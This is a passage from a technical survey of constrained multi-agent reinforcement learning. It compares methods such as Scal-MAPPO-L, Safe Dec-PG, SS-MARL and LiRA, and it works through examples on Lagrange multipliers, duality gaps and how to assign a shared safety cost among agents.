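The paper also states an approximate upper bound on how far the cost can exceed its budget. This bound has the same flaw as MACPO's Lemma 4.3 and fails in the hazard game too. Even a correct bound would apply to $\pi^*$, which the network only approximates.

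### Scal-MAPPO-L: learning from nearby agents

Robots at opposite ends of a warehouse rarely need to know what each other is doing. *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this to replace critics that take the whole state as input. Its method, Scalable MAPPO-Lagrangian (Scal-MAPPO-L), places the agents on a network that links those that interact directly. Each agent chooses actions with a $\kappa$-hop policy, which uses only the states of agents at most $\kappa$ links away. The method evaluates actions with a truncated advantage, which uses only information from the same neighbourhood.

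The saving depends on the network's shape. With $\kappa = 3$, a neighbourhood has at most 7 agents on a line and 25 on a square grid. If every agent is linked to every other, a neighbourhood includes the whole team even with $\kappa = 1$.

#### What one hop leaves out

Suppose five robots, A to E, drive in single file with E at the front. E can stop to collect an extra item that adds 2.5 to the team's reward. The stop delays D, then C, B and A, one step apart, and each delay reduces the team's reward by 1. Without discounting, stopping is worth $2.5 - 4 = -1.5$. At $\kappa = 1$, E's truncated advantage includes only D's delay, so stopping appears to be worth $+1.5$ and E learns to stop.

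| $\kappa$ | Delays counted if each robot always holds up the next | Apparent value of stopping | Delays counted if each does so half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 (everyone) | 4 | −1.5 | 0.94 |

The policy also loses information. At $\kappa = 1$, A sees only B, which stops one step before A must, so A gets too little warning if a robot needs two steps to stop safely. A higher multiplier can't provide the missing warning and can only train A to drive more slowly or keep a longer gap.

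#### The decay assumption

In the last column of the table, truncation works because influence fades with distance, so the agents left out have little effect. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) turns any policy into a $\kappa$-hop policy by fixing the states of all agents more than $\kappa$ hops away at arbitrary values. If the original policy's dependence on other agents decays exponentially with distance, the resulting error in the Lagrangian is of order $\phi^\kappa$ for some $\phi$ below 1. With three hops, this factor is 0.125 at $\phi = 0.5$ but 0.73 at $\phi = 0.9$.

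Discounting somewhat weakens effects on distant agents, whatever the policy, because an effect that travels one link per step reaches them later. But at a discount factor of 0.99, three links weaken it by only 3%.

Whether influence fades also depends on how the agents behave. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) shows that policies that respond smoothly to changes in state can keep influence local even when the agents' actions affect one another strongly. Raising the temperature of an entropy-regularised policy, which makes its choices more random, strengthens this effect but can move the policy further from the best one. If the agents' choices become less random during training, a $\kappa$ that was large enough at the start can become too small. There is little evidence from real systems. *Signal attenuation enables scalable decentralized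 multi-agent reinforcement learning over networks* (Suttle, Sharma and Sadler, 2025) describes applications with such decay as underexplored and proposes radio networks as one, because signals weaken with distance.

#### What the theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues make two decay assumptions and bound the information that truncation can lose. They combine this bound with trust-region bounds to give each agent a local objective, and prove that agents that optimise $\kappa$-hop policies in sequence can improve the joint reward and meet the cost limits. Scal-MAPPO-L is a practical approximation of this procedure.

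Truncation can't correct a cost bound that is already too small. In the hazard game, the two agents are neighbours, so $\kappa = 1$ includes both, but agent 1's cost advantage over its own actions is still zero.

On simulated robots, Scal-MAPPO-L came close to MAPPO-Lagrangian or beat it in some tasks once $\kappa$ was at least 3. One of those tasks divides an Ant robot among four agents. Four agents on a connected network are at most three links apart, so if $\kappa$ counts links between agents, a value of 3 already includes every agent. A convincing test of locality would need a much larger team.

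### Safe Dec-PG: training over a communication network

Scal-MAPPO-L limits what each agent needs to know about the state. Safe Dec-PG, which Lu and colleagues designed for agents without a central trainer, instead lets every agent observe all states and actions but keeps each agent's reward, cost and budget private. The agents try to maximise their average reward while meeting all the cost limits, and each exchanges messages only with its neighbours on a network.

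Each agent $i$ keeps a copy $\theta_i$ of the parameters of the whole team's policy, a multiplier $\lambda_i$ for its own cost, and a vector $y_i$ that estimates the team's average gradient. In one iteration, it mixes its copy with its neighbours' copies and takes a descent step:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\theta_j - \beta\,y_i.$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ is positive only if $i$ and $j$ are neighbours or the same agent, and the weights in each row and column sum to 1. The agent then updates its gradient estimate in a similar way, adding the change in its own gradient $g_i$:

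$$y_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}y_j + g_i^{\text{new}} - g_i^{\text{old}}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of agent $i$'s negative reward plus its multiplier times its cost. Finally, the agent takes an ascent step on its multiplier. The paper states its limits as minimum levels of safety, which become the usual cost budgets with the signs reversed:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ (1-\rho\xi)\lambda_i + \rho(J_i - c_i)\big).$$

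The small number $\xi$ makes the multiplier decay towards zero. This stabilises training, and $\xi$ shrinks over time so that the decay doesn't distort the final result.

An implementer should correct two details in the printed gradient update. The update starts $y_i$ at zero, so the estimate always lacks the first gradient. Starting $y_i$ at agent $i$'s first gradient fixes this. The update also evaluates the new and old gradients with the same multiplier, so a rise in the multiplier doesn't enter the estimate directly. The old gradient should be the one the agent added in the previous update.

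#### How long agreement takes

The mixing in the first formula is the consensus step. Suppose three agents on a line hold copies of one parameter with values 0, 3 and 9. Each end agent gives its own value a weight of 2/3 and its neighbor's a weight of 1/3, while the middle agent gives all three values a weight of 1/3. Without the descent step, the values become 1, 4 and 7, then 2, 4 and 6, and they approach the average of 4.

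Agents in a longer line take much longer to agree. With the same kind of weights, the slowest-fading disagreement halves about every 2 rounds for three agents, every 21 for ten, and every 2,100 for a hundred. Lu and colleagues point out that the number of agents doesn't appear in their convergence rate, but the rate leaves out constants, and training can still be delayed if the network's agents are slow to agree.

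Messages also grow with the number of agents. In the navigation test, five agents each have a policy network with about 1,000 parameters. At every iteration, an agent sends each neighbour a copy of all five policies and an equally large gradient estimate, about 10,000 numbers in total. With a hundred agents and the same hidden layers, each message would contain about 2.5 million numbers, because there are more policies and each network has more inputs.

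#### Does consensus force agents to share a policy?

As Lu and colleagues define the problem, each copy of the parameters contains a separate set for every agent. Consensus makes agents 1 and 2 hold the same parameters for agent 1's policy and the same parameters for agent 2's, but the two policies can still differ. Zhao, Yang and colleagues' objection that consensus makes neighbouring agents share parameters, which can rule out the best joint policy, therefore fails here. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) similarly describes a decentralised approach that assumes homogeneous agents and makes their policies converge.

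Their printed gradient is harder to defend because agent $i$ computes it from the probability of its own action alone. With separate parameters, agent 1 can use this gradient to change its own policy to reduce its own cost, but agent 2 gets no signal about how to change its policy to reduce agent 1's cost. The formula would make more sense if all agents shared one set of parameters, and then the objection would be right. To keep the policies separate, an implementer should use the probability of the joint action, which every agent can calculate because it observes all actions and holds all parameters.

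Lu and colleagues prove that Safe Dec-PG approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer improve the Lagrangian. The number of iterations grows as $1/\epsilon^4$ for an error of $\epsilon$, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Each iteration also needs more episodes, so the total number of episodes grows about 64 times. An exact stationary point meets every cost limit unless a multiplier has reached its cap, but it may not have the highest reward. The theorem also doesn't bound cost during training.

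In the five-agent test, the method kept agents further apart than the same kind of training without limits did, and the reward was similar. *DePAint* extends this kind of decentralised training to peak limits.

### Training small and deploying large

Another way to reduce computation is to train a small team and reuse its policy in a larger one. Du and colleagues do this with Scalable Safe MARL (SS-MARL). Its policy and critics are graph networks, which treat agents as nodes and pass messages along links. The same weights process every message, so the number of parameters doesn't depend on the number of agents. Each layer carries information one link further, so a three-layer network draws on information from about as far away as a 3-hop policy does. SS-MARL still uses a second-order step like MACPO's, and adds a recovery step for agents with several costs.

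Du and colleagues trained on three agents and tested on teams of up to 96. The larger team can exceed the cost budget because the number of pairs that could collide rises from 3 to 4,560. If the floor area stays the same, each agent meets others far more often than in training, and the policy is no longer being updated to reduce the cost. An engineer who adds agents after training should measure the cost again at the new team size and density.

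For very large teams of interchangeable agents, *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2024) replaces the list of individual states with their distribution, such as the fraction of robots in each aisle. The size of this description doesn't grow with the number of robots, but it can't show whether a particular robot exceeds its own budget. *Distributed Scalable Coupled Policy Algorithm for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that mean-field methods still need a shared global state. Its algorithm instead uses truncated values and lets an agent's policy depend on its neighbours' parameters, but it maximises reward without a cost limit.

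### The methods side by side

The table compares what each method needs during training and what its theory promises.

| Method | Information needed | Order of updates | Cost per update | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | Whole state for the critics | One agent at a time | High: Hessian products and a line search | Covers only an idealised version, and its cost bound can fail |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | Whole state for the critics | One agent at a time | Moderate: ordinary gradients | None |
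| MAFOCOPS | Whole state for the critics | One agent at a time | Moderate: ordinary gradients | Approximate limit on excess cost, with the same flaw as MACPO's |
| Scal-MAPPO-L | States and actions within $\kappa$ links | One agent at a time | Moderate: ordinary gradients with smaller critic inputs | Covers an idealised version, if influence decays with distance |
| Safe Dec-PG | All states and actions, own reward and cost, neighbours' parameters | All agents together | Ordinary gradients, but large messages | Approaches a stationary point; no limit on cost during training |
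| SS-MARL | Local observations and messages | Shared network | High: second-order step, but on a small team | None that carries over to a larger team |

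## One multiplier for the team or one for each agent

When a team shares one cost budget, the designer can use a single multiplier or give every agent its own. If the agents also share one reward, separate multipliers have no benefit when they start equal and usually reduce the reward when they start at different values. Unequal multipliers can help when agents have individual rewards that depend on one another's actions. Under either design, there may be no multiplier that leads agents acting independently to the best joint policy.

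### Equal feedback keeps multipliers equal

If each agent $i$ has its own multiplier $\lambda_i$ on the same shared cost and updates it by the usual rule, every update uses the same excess over the budget. Multipliers that start equal and use the same step size therefore stay equal throughout training, and the team learns exactly what it would have learned with one common multiplier.

Different starting values or step sizes lead to different final multipliers. In an invented example, two agents choose activity levels $x_1$ and $x_2$. The team's reward is $-(x_1-2)^2-(x_2-1)^2$, and the shared cost $x_1+x_2$ may be at most 1. Each agent raises its activity until the marginal reward falls to its multiplier, so $x_1 = 2-\lambda_1/2$ and $x_2 = 1-\lambda_2/2$. The cost equals its limit whenever $\lambda_1+\lambda_2=4$.

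| Starting multipliers | Step sizes | Final multipliers | Activity levels | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Equal | 2 and 2 | (1, 0) | −2 |
| 2 and 0 | Equal | 3 and 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | −2.5 |
| 0 and 0 | 3 to 1 | 3 and 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | −2.5 |
| 4 and 0 | Equal | 4 and 0 | (0, 1) | −4 |

In the second row, each update adds the same amount to both multipliers, so they stay 2 apart, as they were at the start. In the third row, the ratio between the multipliers equals the ratio between their step sizes. Nobody chose these values, and you couldn't see them in a plot of the cost, because all four teams end exactly at the budget.

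Equal multipliers are best here because they leave no way to raise the reward by shifting activity between the agents at the same total cost. At (0.5, 0.5), a small increase in activity raises the reward by 3 per unit for agent 1 but only 1 per unit for agent 2. Moving 0.1 units of activity from agent 2 to agent 1 leaves the cost unchanged and raises the reward from −2.5 to −2.32. Such shifts stop helping when the two rates are equal, and in a convex problem like this one, that point is optimal. In a non-convex problem, a smooth optimum still has equal multipliers, but worse points can have them too.

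A designer should use one multiplier per limit, not one per agent. If every agent has its own budget, each budget needs a multiplier, as in *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*. To maximise a team reward, the update should penalise every agent whose actions affect a cost, using that cost's multiplier. MAPPO-Lagrangian's update penalises only the agent that incurs the cost, so an agent that causes another agent's cost receives no penalty for it.

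Without a central trainer, each agent has to store its own multiplier. In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, the agents keep local estimates of the multipliers for their shared limits. Because they are all estimating the same multipliers, a lasting difference between their estimates is an error.

### Individual rewards that affect one another

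Now let the two agents have separate rewards. Agent 2's reward is still $-(x_2-1)^2$, but agent 1's is $-(x_1-2)^2+2x_2$, because agent 2's activity also helps agent 1. Welfare is the sum of the two rewards. Agent 2's reward doesn't include the benefit to agent 1, so both agents respond to the multipliers as before. Equal multipliers again lead to (1, 0), where welfare is −2. Multipliers of 3 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2 lead to (0.5, 0.5), where welfare is −1.5, the highest possible within the budget. Agent 2's lower multiplier compensates for the benefit missing from its reward.

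Training both agents on the sum of their rewards solves the same problem without unequal multipliers. Agent 2 then takes the benefit into account, and a common multiplier of 3 leads to (0.5, 0.5). With hundreds of agents, however, each agent's effect on the sum is hard to detect.

Different rewards alone don't justify giving agents different multipliers. If no agent's reward depends on the others' actions and welfare counts everyone equally, a shared multiplier already makes each agent cut back where it loses least. In one of the exact examples by Cao and colleagues, equal shares of the penalty are best if the welfare weights are equal, but not otherwise.

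### Equilibria under a shared limit

When agents have individual rewards, there may be no joint policy that is best for all of them, so theorists usually look for an equilibrium. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a joint policy that meets every limit and in which no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own policy without breaking a limit. It is called "generalised" because the shared limit makes each agent's permitted choices depend on what the others do.

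There can be many generalised Nash equilibria. In the example with one team reward, every split of the budget between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is an equilibrium, because neither agent can do more without exceeding the budget, and doing less would lower the reward. The reward ranges from −2 to −4 across these equilibria, so a proof that an algorithm reaches one of them guarantees little about how well the team performs.

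In 1965, Rosen defined normalised equilibria, which narrow the choice by fixing the ratios between the agents' multipliers in advance. Under suitable convexity conditions, each set of ratios selects exactly one equilibrium. Setting all the multipliers equal gives what control theorists call a variational equilibrium. *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (2026) describes this as the standard convention for dynamic games because it removes the ambiguity about the multipliers and keeps the computation manageable, though neither reason concerns welfare.

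### LiRA: learning the shares

Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA), which Cao and colleagues introduced in October 2026, learns the ratios during training. It keeps one multiplier $\lambda$ for each shared cost and gives agent $i$ a responsibility share $\rho_i \ge 0$, with all shares summing to 1. With $N$ agents and one cost $c$, agent $i$ trains on the modified reward

$$r_i - N\lambda\rho_i\,c.$$

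With equal shares, every agent has the same penalty weight, $\lambda$. In the two-agent example, shares of 0.75 and 0.25 with a multiplier of 2 give penalty weights of 3 and 1. The multiplier still depends on the team's total cost, so the shares redistribute the penalty without changing the budget.

Cao and colleagues prove that each set of positive shares gives a unique normalised equilibrium, which changes smoothly with the shares. As the shares change, every binding limit stays exactly at its budget, while welfare may rise or fall. Neural network policies violate the theorem's assumptions, which are that each agent's reward is concave in its own choice, the costs are convex, the same limits stay binding, and strong monotonicity holds (roughly, agents react more to their own choices than to one another's).

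An agent's share can also differ from one limit to another. In a second exact example, with two limits, the best welfare is −0.375 if each agent can have a different share of each limit and −0.5 if each agent must have the same share of both.

#### The lookahead gradient

LiRA doesn't wait for an equilibrium. It estimates how the shares affect welfare after a few more training updates:

1. From a saved checkpoint, the algorithm runs $M$ independent copies of the team for $q$ updates each, using the current shares and collecting new data for every update.
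2. It measures each copy's welfare in new runs, using the original rewards.
3. It estimates the gradient of welfare with respect to the shares and adjusts them.
4. It discards the copies, returns to the checkpoint and trains the real team for $u$ updates with the new shares.

The gradient has two terms because the shares influence training in two ways. They change the update that the agents compute from a given batch, and they change the data that the updated agents collect next. If $\phi$ stands for the parameters that determine the shares, $W$ for final welfare and $s_t$ for the derivative of the log-probability of batch $t$ with respect to $\phi$, then

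$$\nabla_\phi V_q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{dW}{d\phi}\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[W\sum_{t=0}^{q-1}s_t\Big],$$

where $V_q$ is expected welfare after $q$ updates. The first batch comes from the checkpoint's policies, which the new shares haven't affected, so the second term needs at least two updates. To reduce noise in that term, the algorithm subtracts the average welfare of the other copies from each copy's welfare.

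The copies need a lot of extra data. In CityLearn, one of the paper's tasks, each cycle uses 10 batches for the real team, 16 for the copies' updates, and 8 runs of the same length to measure welfare. An engineer with a fixed simulation budget should therefore compare LiRA with a team whose agents all have the same multiplier and that trains on 3.4 times as much data.

#### Results on four tasks

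Cao and colleagues compare LiRA against equal shares and against a separate multiplier for each agent. In CityLearn, three buildings control their energy devices for comfort and share a limit on electricity use above a grid cap. In MABIM, 400 agents manage stock, with limits on rejected orders on two warehouse-to-store links. In Harvest, seven agents collect a common resource, and in MetaDrive, four cars share a limit on safety events. The table gives means and standard deviations over three training seeds, or six for MetaDrive.

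| Task and measure | Budget | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityLearn: welfare (thousands) | | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
| CityLearn: grid excess (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| MABIM: welfare (millions) | | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
| MABIM: rejections, first link (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 ± 0.25 | 21.56 ± 0.23 | 21.30 ± 0.18 |
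| MABIM: rejections, second link (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 ± 2.31 | 27.54 ± 2.21 | 28.68 ± 0.90 |
| Harvest: welfare | | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
| Harvest: shared cost | 68 | 33.24 ± 10.08 | 33.38 ± 5.18 | 36.82 ± 2.40 |
| MetaDrive: welfare | | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
| MetaDrive: safety events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 ± 0.343 | 1.337 ± 1.466 | 0.890 ± 0.407 |

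The first two methods have identical scores in CityLearn because the three multipliers started equal, received the same feedback, and so stayed equal.

LiRA has the highest mean welfare in every task, but the evidence on cost is weaker. In MABIM, all three methods exceed the first budget, LiRA by about 5% and the others by about 6%. In CityLearn, LiRA's mean cost is just within the budget, but the standard deviation over three seeds is 7.48, so at least one run must have reached 33 kWh or more. By the same reasoning, at least one LiRA run in MetaDrive was over its budget. The differences in MetaDrive welfare are also small compared with the variation between seeds.

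In Harvest, every method used only about half the budget. A converged multiplier would then be zero and the shares would have no effect, so the equilibrium theorem can't explain LiRA's higher welfare there. The gain must come from what the agents learned while the multiplier was still positive, or from chance.

#### Why the buildings improved

Cao and colleagues examine one CityLearn seed in detail. Under equal shares, Building 1 was too cold for 314 of 719 steps and Building 2 for 232, while Building 3 tended to be too warm. LiRA gave Buildings 1, 2 and 3 shares of 0.395, 0.387 and 0.218. All three buildings then cooled less, and the grid excess fell from 25.42 to 23.78 kWh. Building 1's reward rose by 4,430 and Building 2's by 480, while Building 3's fell by 30.

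An overcooled building gains comfort and saves electricity by cooling less, so this isn't a trade-off between agents under a fixed budget, and a fully trained agent would have cooled less whatever the multiplier. The buildings with equal multipliers evidently hadn't finished learning. Under the published settings, the real team trains for 3,600 steps, about five episodes, and longer training might have removed much of the difference.

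The multiplier also stayed close to its starting value of 2. It changed once in each of 30 cycles, by 0.05 times the excess per step over a budget of 0.04 kWh. Even if the buildings had used twice their budget throughout, it would have risen only to 2.06. The CityLearn comparison therefore tests how to divide a nearly fixed penalty during a short training run.

LiRA is also sensitive to its settings. Cao and colleagues changed one at a time in CityLearn, using the same three seeds:

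| Setting | Welfare (thousands) | Grid excess (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Main: $q=2$, $M=8$, step size 0.05 | −14.51 | 28.73 |
| 3 updates ahead | −18.13 | 29.34 |
| 4 updates ahead | −19.03 | 31.52 |
| 4 copies | −16.02 | 28.91 |
| 12 copies | −16.68 | 29.12 |
| Step size 0.025 | −20.67 | 32.97 |
| Step size 0.10 | −15.78 | 32.75 |

Three of the six alternative settings have lower welfare than equal shares, and all six exceed the budget on average. The score is lower with 12 copies than with 8, even though more copies should make the gradient estimate more accurate, which suggests that chance plays a large part. The main result also comes from the setting that did best of the seven on the seeds used to compare them, so it is probably optimistic. Before adopting LiRA, a designer should choose its settings on one group of seeds and test them on another.

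### Whether a best multiplier exists

The examples so far assume that some value of the multiplier leads the agents to the best policy within the budget. The duality gap is the difference between the best reward within the budget and the optimal value of the multiplier version of the problem. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for a single agent if the class of policies is general enough.

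As in the earlier example of two joint plans, a single agent can mix policies to use its budget exactly, but independent agents can't coordinate their random choices. Expected reward and cost are linear in how often each action occurs in each state, so a mixture of two policies earns the same mixture of their rewards. For independent agents, however, the probability of a joint action must be the product of their own probabilities:

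$$\boldsymbol\pi(a^1,a^2|s) = \pi^1(a^1|s)\,\pi^2(a^2|s).$$

The average of two joint policies of this form usually does not have this form. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a team reward and one shared cost. Each agent chooses A or B once, and the expected cost must be at most 0.5.

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
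|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | Reward 3, cost 0 | Reward 2, cost 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | Reward 2, cost 0 | Reward 4, cost 1 |

The best independent policies choose B about 71% of the time, for an expected reward of 3.09 and a cost of 0.5. No multiplier value produces these policies. With a multiplier below 1, both agents always choose B and exceed the cost limit, while with one above 1, both always choose A and use none of the allowed cost. At exactly 1, these two outcomes tie. The multiplier version of the problem has a value of 3.5, which is the expected reward if the agents could toss one coin together and both choose A on heads and B on tails. The duality gap is therefore about 0.41.

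A multiplier can be consistent with the best policy without leading the team to it. If agent 2 keeps choosing B 71% of the time, agent 1 has a single-agent problem, so a multiplier of about 1.59 makes it indifferent between A and B. But when both agents respond to that multiplier together, they both switch to A. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026), which models two cars that must avoid a collision, characterises the game's equilibria under the weaker assumption that each player has no duality gap when the others' policies are fixed.

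For independent policies, the gap can remain even if each agent alone can always bring the cost strictly below its limit, whatever the others do. *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu) claims that this condition removes the gap, but the game above still has one, although either agent can make the cost zero by choosing A.

#### A counterexample and a method without multipliers

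*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) gives a game in which the multiplier method never finds a feasible policy. The conference also listed the paper as *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents repeatedly choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 when their choices match. The discount factor is 0.5, so the largest possible discounted total reward is 2. The discounted totals of 0–0 matches and of 1–1 matches must each be at least 1/8.

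If the agents choose 0 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the problem is to maximise $2pq + 2(1-p)(1-q)$ while each of the two terms is at least 1/8. The best independent policies have $p=q=1/4$ or $p=q=3/4$ and earn 1.25. The multiplier version has a value of 2, which leaves a gap of 0.75. As the multipliers change, the agents alternate between always choosing 0 and always choosing 1, and each of these policies reduces one of the terms to 0, below the required 1/8.

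Chen and colleagues also derive a general bound for methods that alternate between policy and multiplier updates. The shortfall in reward shrinks as training continues, but the bound on constraint violation includes twice the duality gap, which more training doesn't remove.

Their alternative uses no multipliers. At each iteration, it checks the limits in random order. If the agents violate one by more than a tolerance, they all update to improve the corresponding safety score. Otherwise, they update to improve reward. In the matching game, it comes close to the best independent policy from suitable starting points.

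It has a different weakness. Each agent estimates its own advantage as if the others kept their old policies, and these estimates may not add up to the joint advantage. The remaining error depends on the gap between their sum and the joint advantage. In a second game, the agents must match at least 90% of the time, and only a 0–0 match earns reward. If they start with $p+q=1$, for example at 0.3 and 0.7, each moves towards the other's old choice. Their probabilities always sum to 1, so they match at most half the time. The multiplier method solves this game in one iteration. Updating the agents in turn would break the symmetry unless both started at exactly 0.5.

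#### Sharing a random signal

The duality gap disappears if agents can coordinate their random choices. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves strong duality for partially observed problems with a convex set of joint policies. Chen, Ma and Zhou prove that the gap is zero for correlated equilibria, in which agents may coordinate through a common signal.

A designer can provide such a signal by giving all agents the same random number at the start of each episode, or by saving several checkpoints and drawing one for the whole team. In the matching game, a team that uses each of the two alternating policies half the time earns 2 and meets both requirements on average. All agents must use the same draw, because separate draws would bring back the mismatches. This approach suits only limits on averages. With the shared coin in Alatur and colleagues' game, for example, half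 the episodes still have a cost of 1.

### What the convergence proofs cover

Most proofs for constrained teams guarantee only an equilibrium, which can be worse than the best feasible policy. Alatur and colleagues' algorithm starts from a feasible joint policy. In each round, every agent finds its best feasible response to the others' current policies, and only the agent with the largest gain changes its policy. The algorithm stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount. If both agents start on A in the A–B game, neither gains by switching alone, so the algorithm stops at once with a reward of 3.

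The algorithm assumes a finite number of states and actions, a fixed horizon, and a potential function, which is a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as an agent's reward when that agent changes its policy. A shared reward always provides one. If the agents can sample any state in a simulator, the bound on the number of samples grows with the eighth power of the horizon, so doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by 256. If they must explore safely, it grows with the tenth power. These bounds show that learning is possible but are far too large for planning a training run. In *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Jordan, Barakat and He (2024) remove the need for a coordinator by letting the agents learn independently. Their goal is also an approximate equilibrium.

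Other results do not need a potential function but change what counts as a solution. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* gives each agent a multiplier for its own limit. The agents repeatedly use the current multipliers to form a game without limits, solve it, simulate the result, and adjust the multipliers. The whole sequence of policies converges to a feasible equilibrium that changes over time, so an engineer who deploys only the last policy loses the guarantee. The method also requires the agents to solve each of these games, which is hard in general.

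Li and Azizan note in their review of earlier work that provably efficient multiplier methods also exist for episodic games between two opponents. In those games one player's gain is the other's loss, so the results don't carry over to a cooperating team.

Li and Azizan's own proof covers cooperating agents with limits that apply at every state. Instead of using multipliers, their method turns each limit into a set of actions permitted in the current state. The agents then improve their policies one at a time within these sets until no agent can improve by changing only its own policy. With ten agents and five actions each, this takes 50 evaluations per state instead of the nearly 10 million needed to compare all joint actions. The proof assumes that the same joint action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and that the algorithm computes all values exactly. Li and Azizan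 present the proof for finite state and action spaces and say that it extends to compact ones. Their neural network version, MADAC, only approximates this procedure, so the proof doesn't cover it.

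## Finding which agent caused a violation

The simplest way to train on a shared cost is to penalize every agent for all of it, regardless of which agents should have acted differently. Credit assignment methods instead give each agent a more specific signal. Researchers developed most of these methods for reward, and using them for cost raises some new problems.

### What goes wrong when every agent gets the full cost

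Suppose one warehouse robot drives down an empty aisle while another, far away, bumps into a shelf. If both receive the cost of the bump, the update makes the first robot less likely to use that aisle, although its action was harmless. This error averages out over many episodes because distant bumps do not depend on the first robot's route, so the shared cost is correct on average but noisy.

The noise in the team's total grows with the number of agents. Suppose each robot takes a careful route half the time, with a 5% chance of a bump, and a hasty route otherwise, with a 15% chance. To measure this difference of 10 percentage points with a standard error of 5 points, a robot needs about 70 episodes of each route if it sees only its own bumps. If it sees only the team's total, it needs about 720 episodes of each route in a team of ten and 7,200 in a team of a hundred.

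Small teams can have trouble too. Zheng and colleagues describe three robots that push a package to the right until it hits an obstacle. To get past, one robot has to push upwards while the other two keep pushing right. The shared cost makes all three less likely to repeat what they did, so they may all stop pushing right. The package then avoids the obstacle but never reaches the goal.

### The cause of a violation and the cheapest way to avoid it

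The agent that causes a violation isn't always the one that should change. Suppose robots A and B collide if both enter a corridor. The team loses 5 points of reward if A waits and 1 point if B waits. A collision has a cost of 1 and the multiplier is 3, so the penalty is 3. If each robot's penalty reflects the full effect of its own action, the robots reach the best outcome. A enters because waiting would lose 5 points, which is more than the penalty, and B waits because waiting loses only 1.

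Now suppose an investigator finds A 90% at fault because it was speeding, and the designer divides a total penalty of 6 accordingly. A waits because its penalty is 5.4, and B enters because its penalty is 0.6. The team avoids the collision but loses 5 points instead of 1. Each agent needs to learn the effect of its action on the total cost, which can be very different from its share of the fault.

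A designer can also ignore which agent was at fault and search for the division of the team's unused cost budget that works best. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this for two four-legged robots that carry a load together. Its method divides the unused budget between the robots at each update. A robot with a larger share can make larger changes to its policy and may take the lead.

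The best division isn't known in advance, so the method treats it as a black box. It fits a statistical model to the team's recent results, measured as weighted reward minus weighted cost, and tries the division with the largest expected improvement. The search covers one number for two robots and nine for ten. LiRA likewise chooses its shares by their effect on welfare.

In simulation, the robots had to pass through a gate 1.5 m wide. The table shows 30 trials per method:

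| Method | Trials with a collision | Trials that reached the goal | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, with cost as a fixed penalty | 90.0% | 10.0% | |
| MACPO, with the learned division | 0% | 6.7% | 32.0 s |
| Multipliers, equal division | 6.7% | 53.3% | 26.8 s |
| Multipliers, learned division | 0% | 100% | 18.3 s |

The robots with an equal division mostly failed by lingering in front of the gate. The trials differ in the robots' starting positions, so they don't measure how much the results vary between training runs. Lei and colleagues also ran the learned policy on real robots, which switched from side by side to single file to pass through a 1.2 m gate.

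### Comparing an action with its alternatives

A method can estimate an agent's effect on the cost by comparing the actual cost with what it would have been if only that agent had acted differently. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a difference reward as the team's reward minus the reward it would have received without the agent. The same subtraction works for cost. In the warehouse example, it removes the other robots' bumps, so a robot in a team of a hundred again needs about 70 episodes per route.

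Difference rewards need a simulator, or a known formula for the cost, that can evaluate the team without one agent. If the agent can't be removed, the designer has to choose a default action for it, and that action may itself cause a violation. For example, a robot that stands still in a corridor may cause a crash. The computation also grows with the number of agents, because each one needs a separate simulation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which trains teams of language models, describes naive versions of this comparison as too computationally demanding for long outputs.

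To analyze a single crash, an engineer can restore the episode's random seed and replay it with one agent braking at one earlier step. Trying this for each of four agents at each of the last 50 steps takes 200 replays, which is a manageable amount of computation. The replays show which agents could have prevented the crash on their own, and the latest step at which each could have done so.

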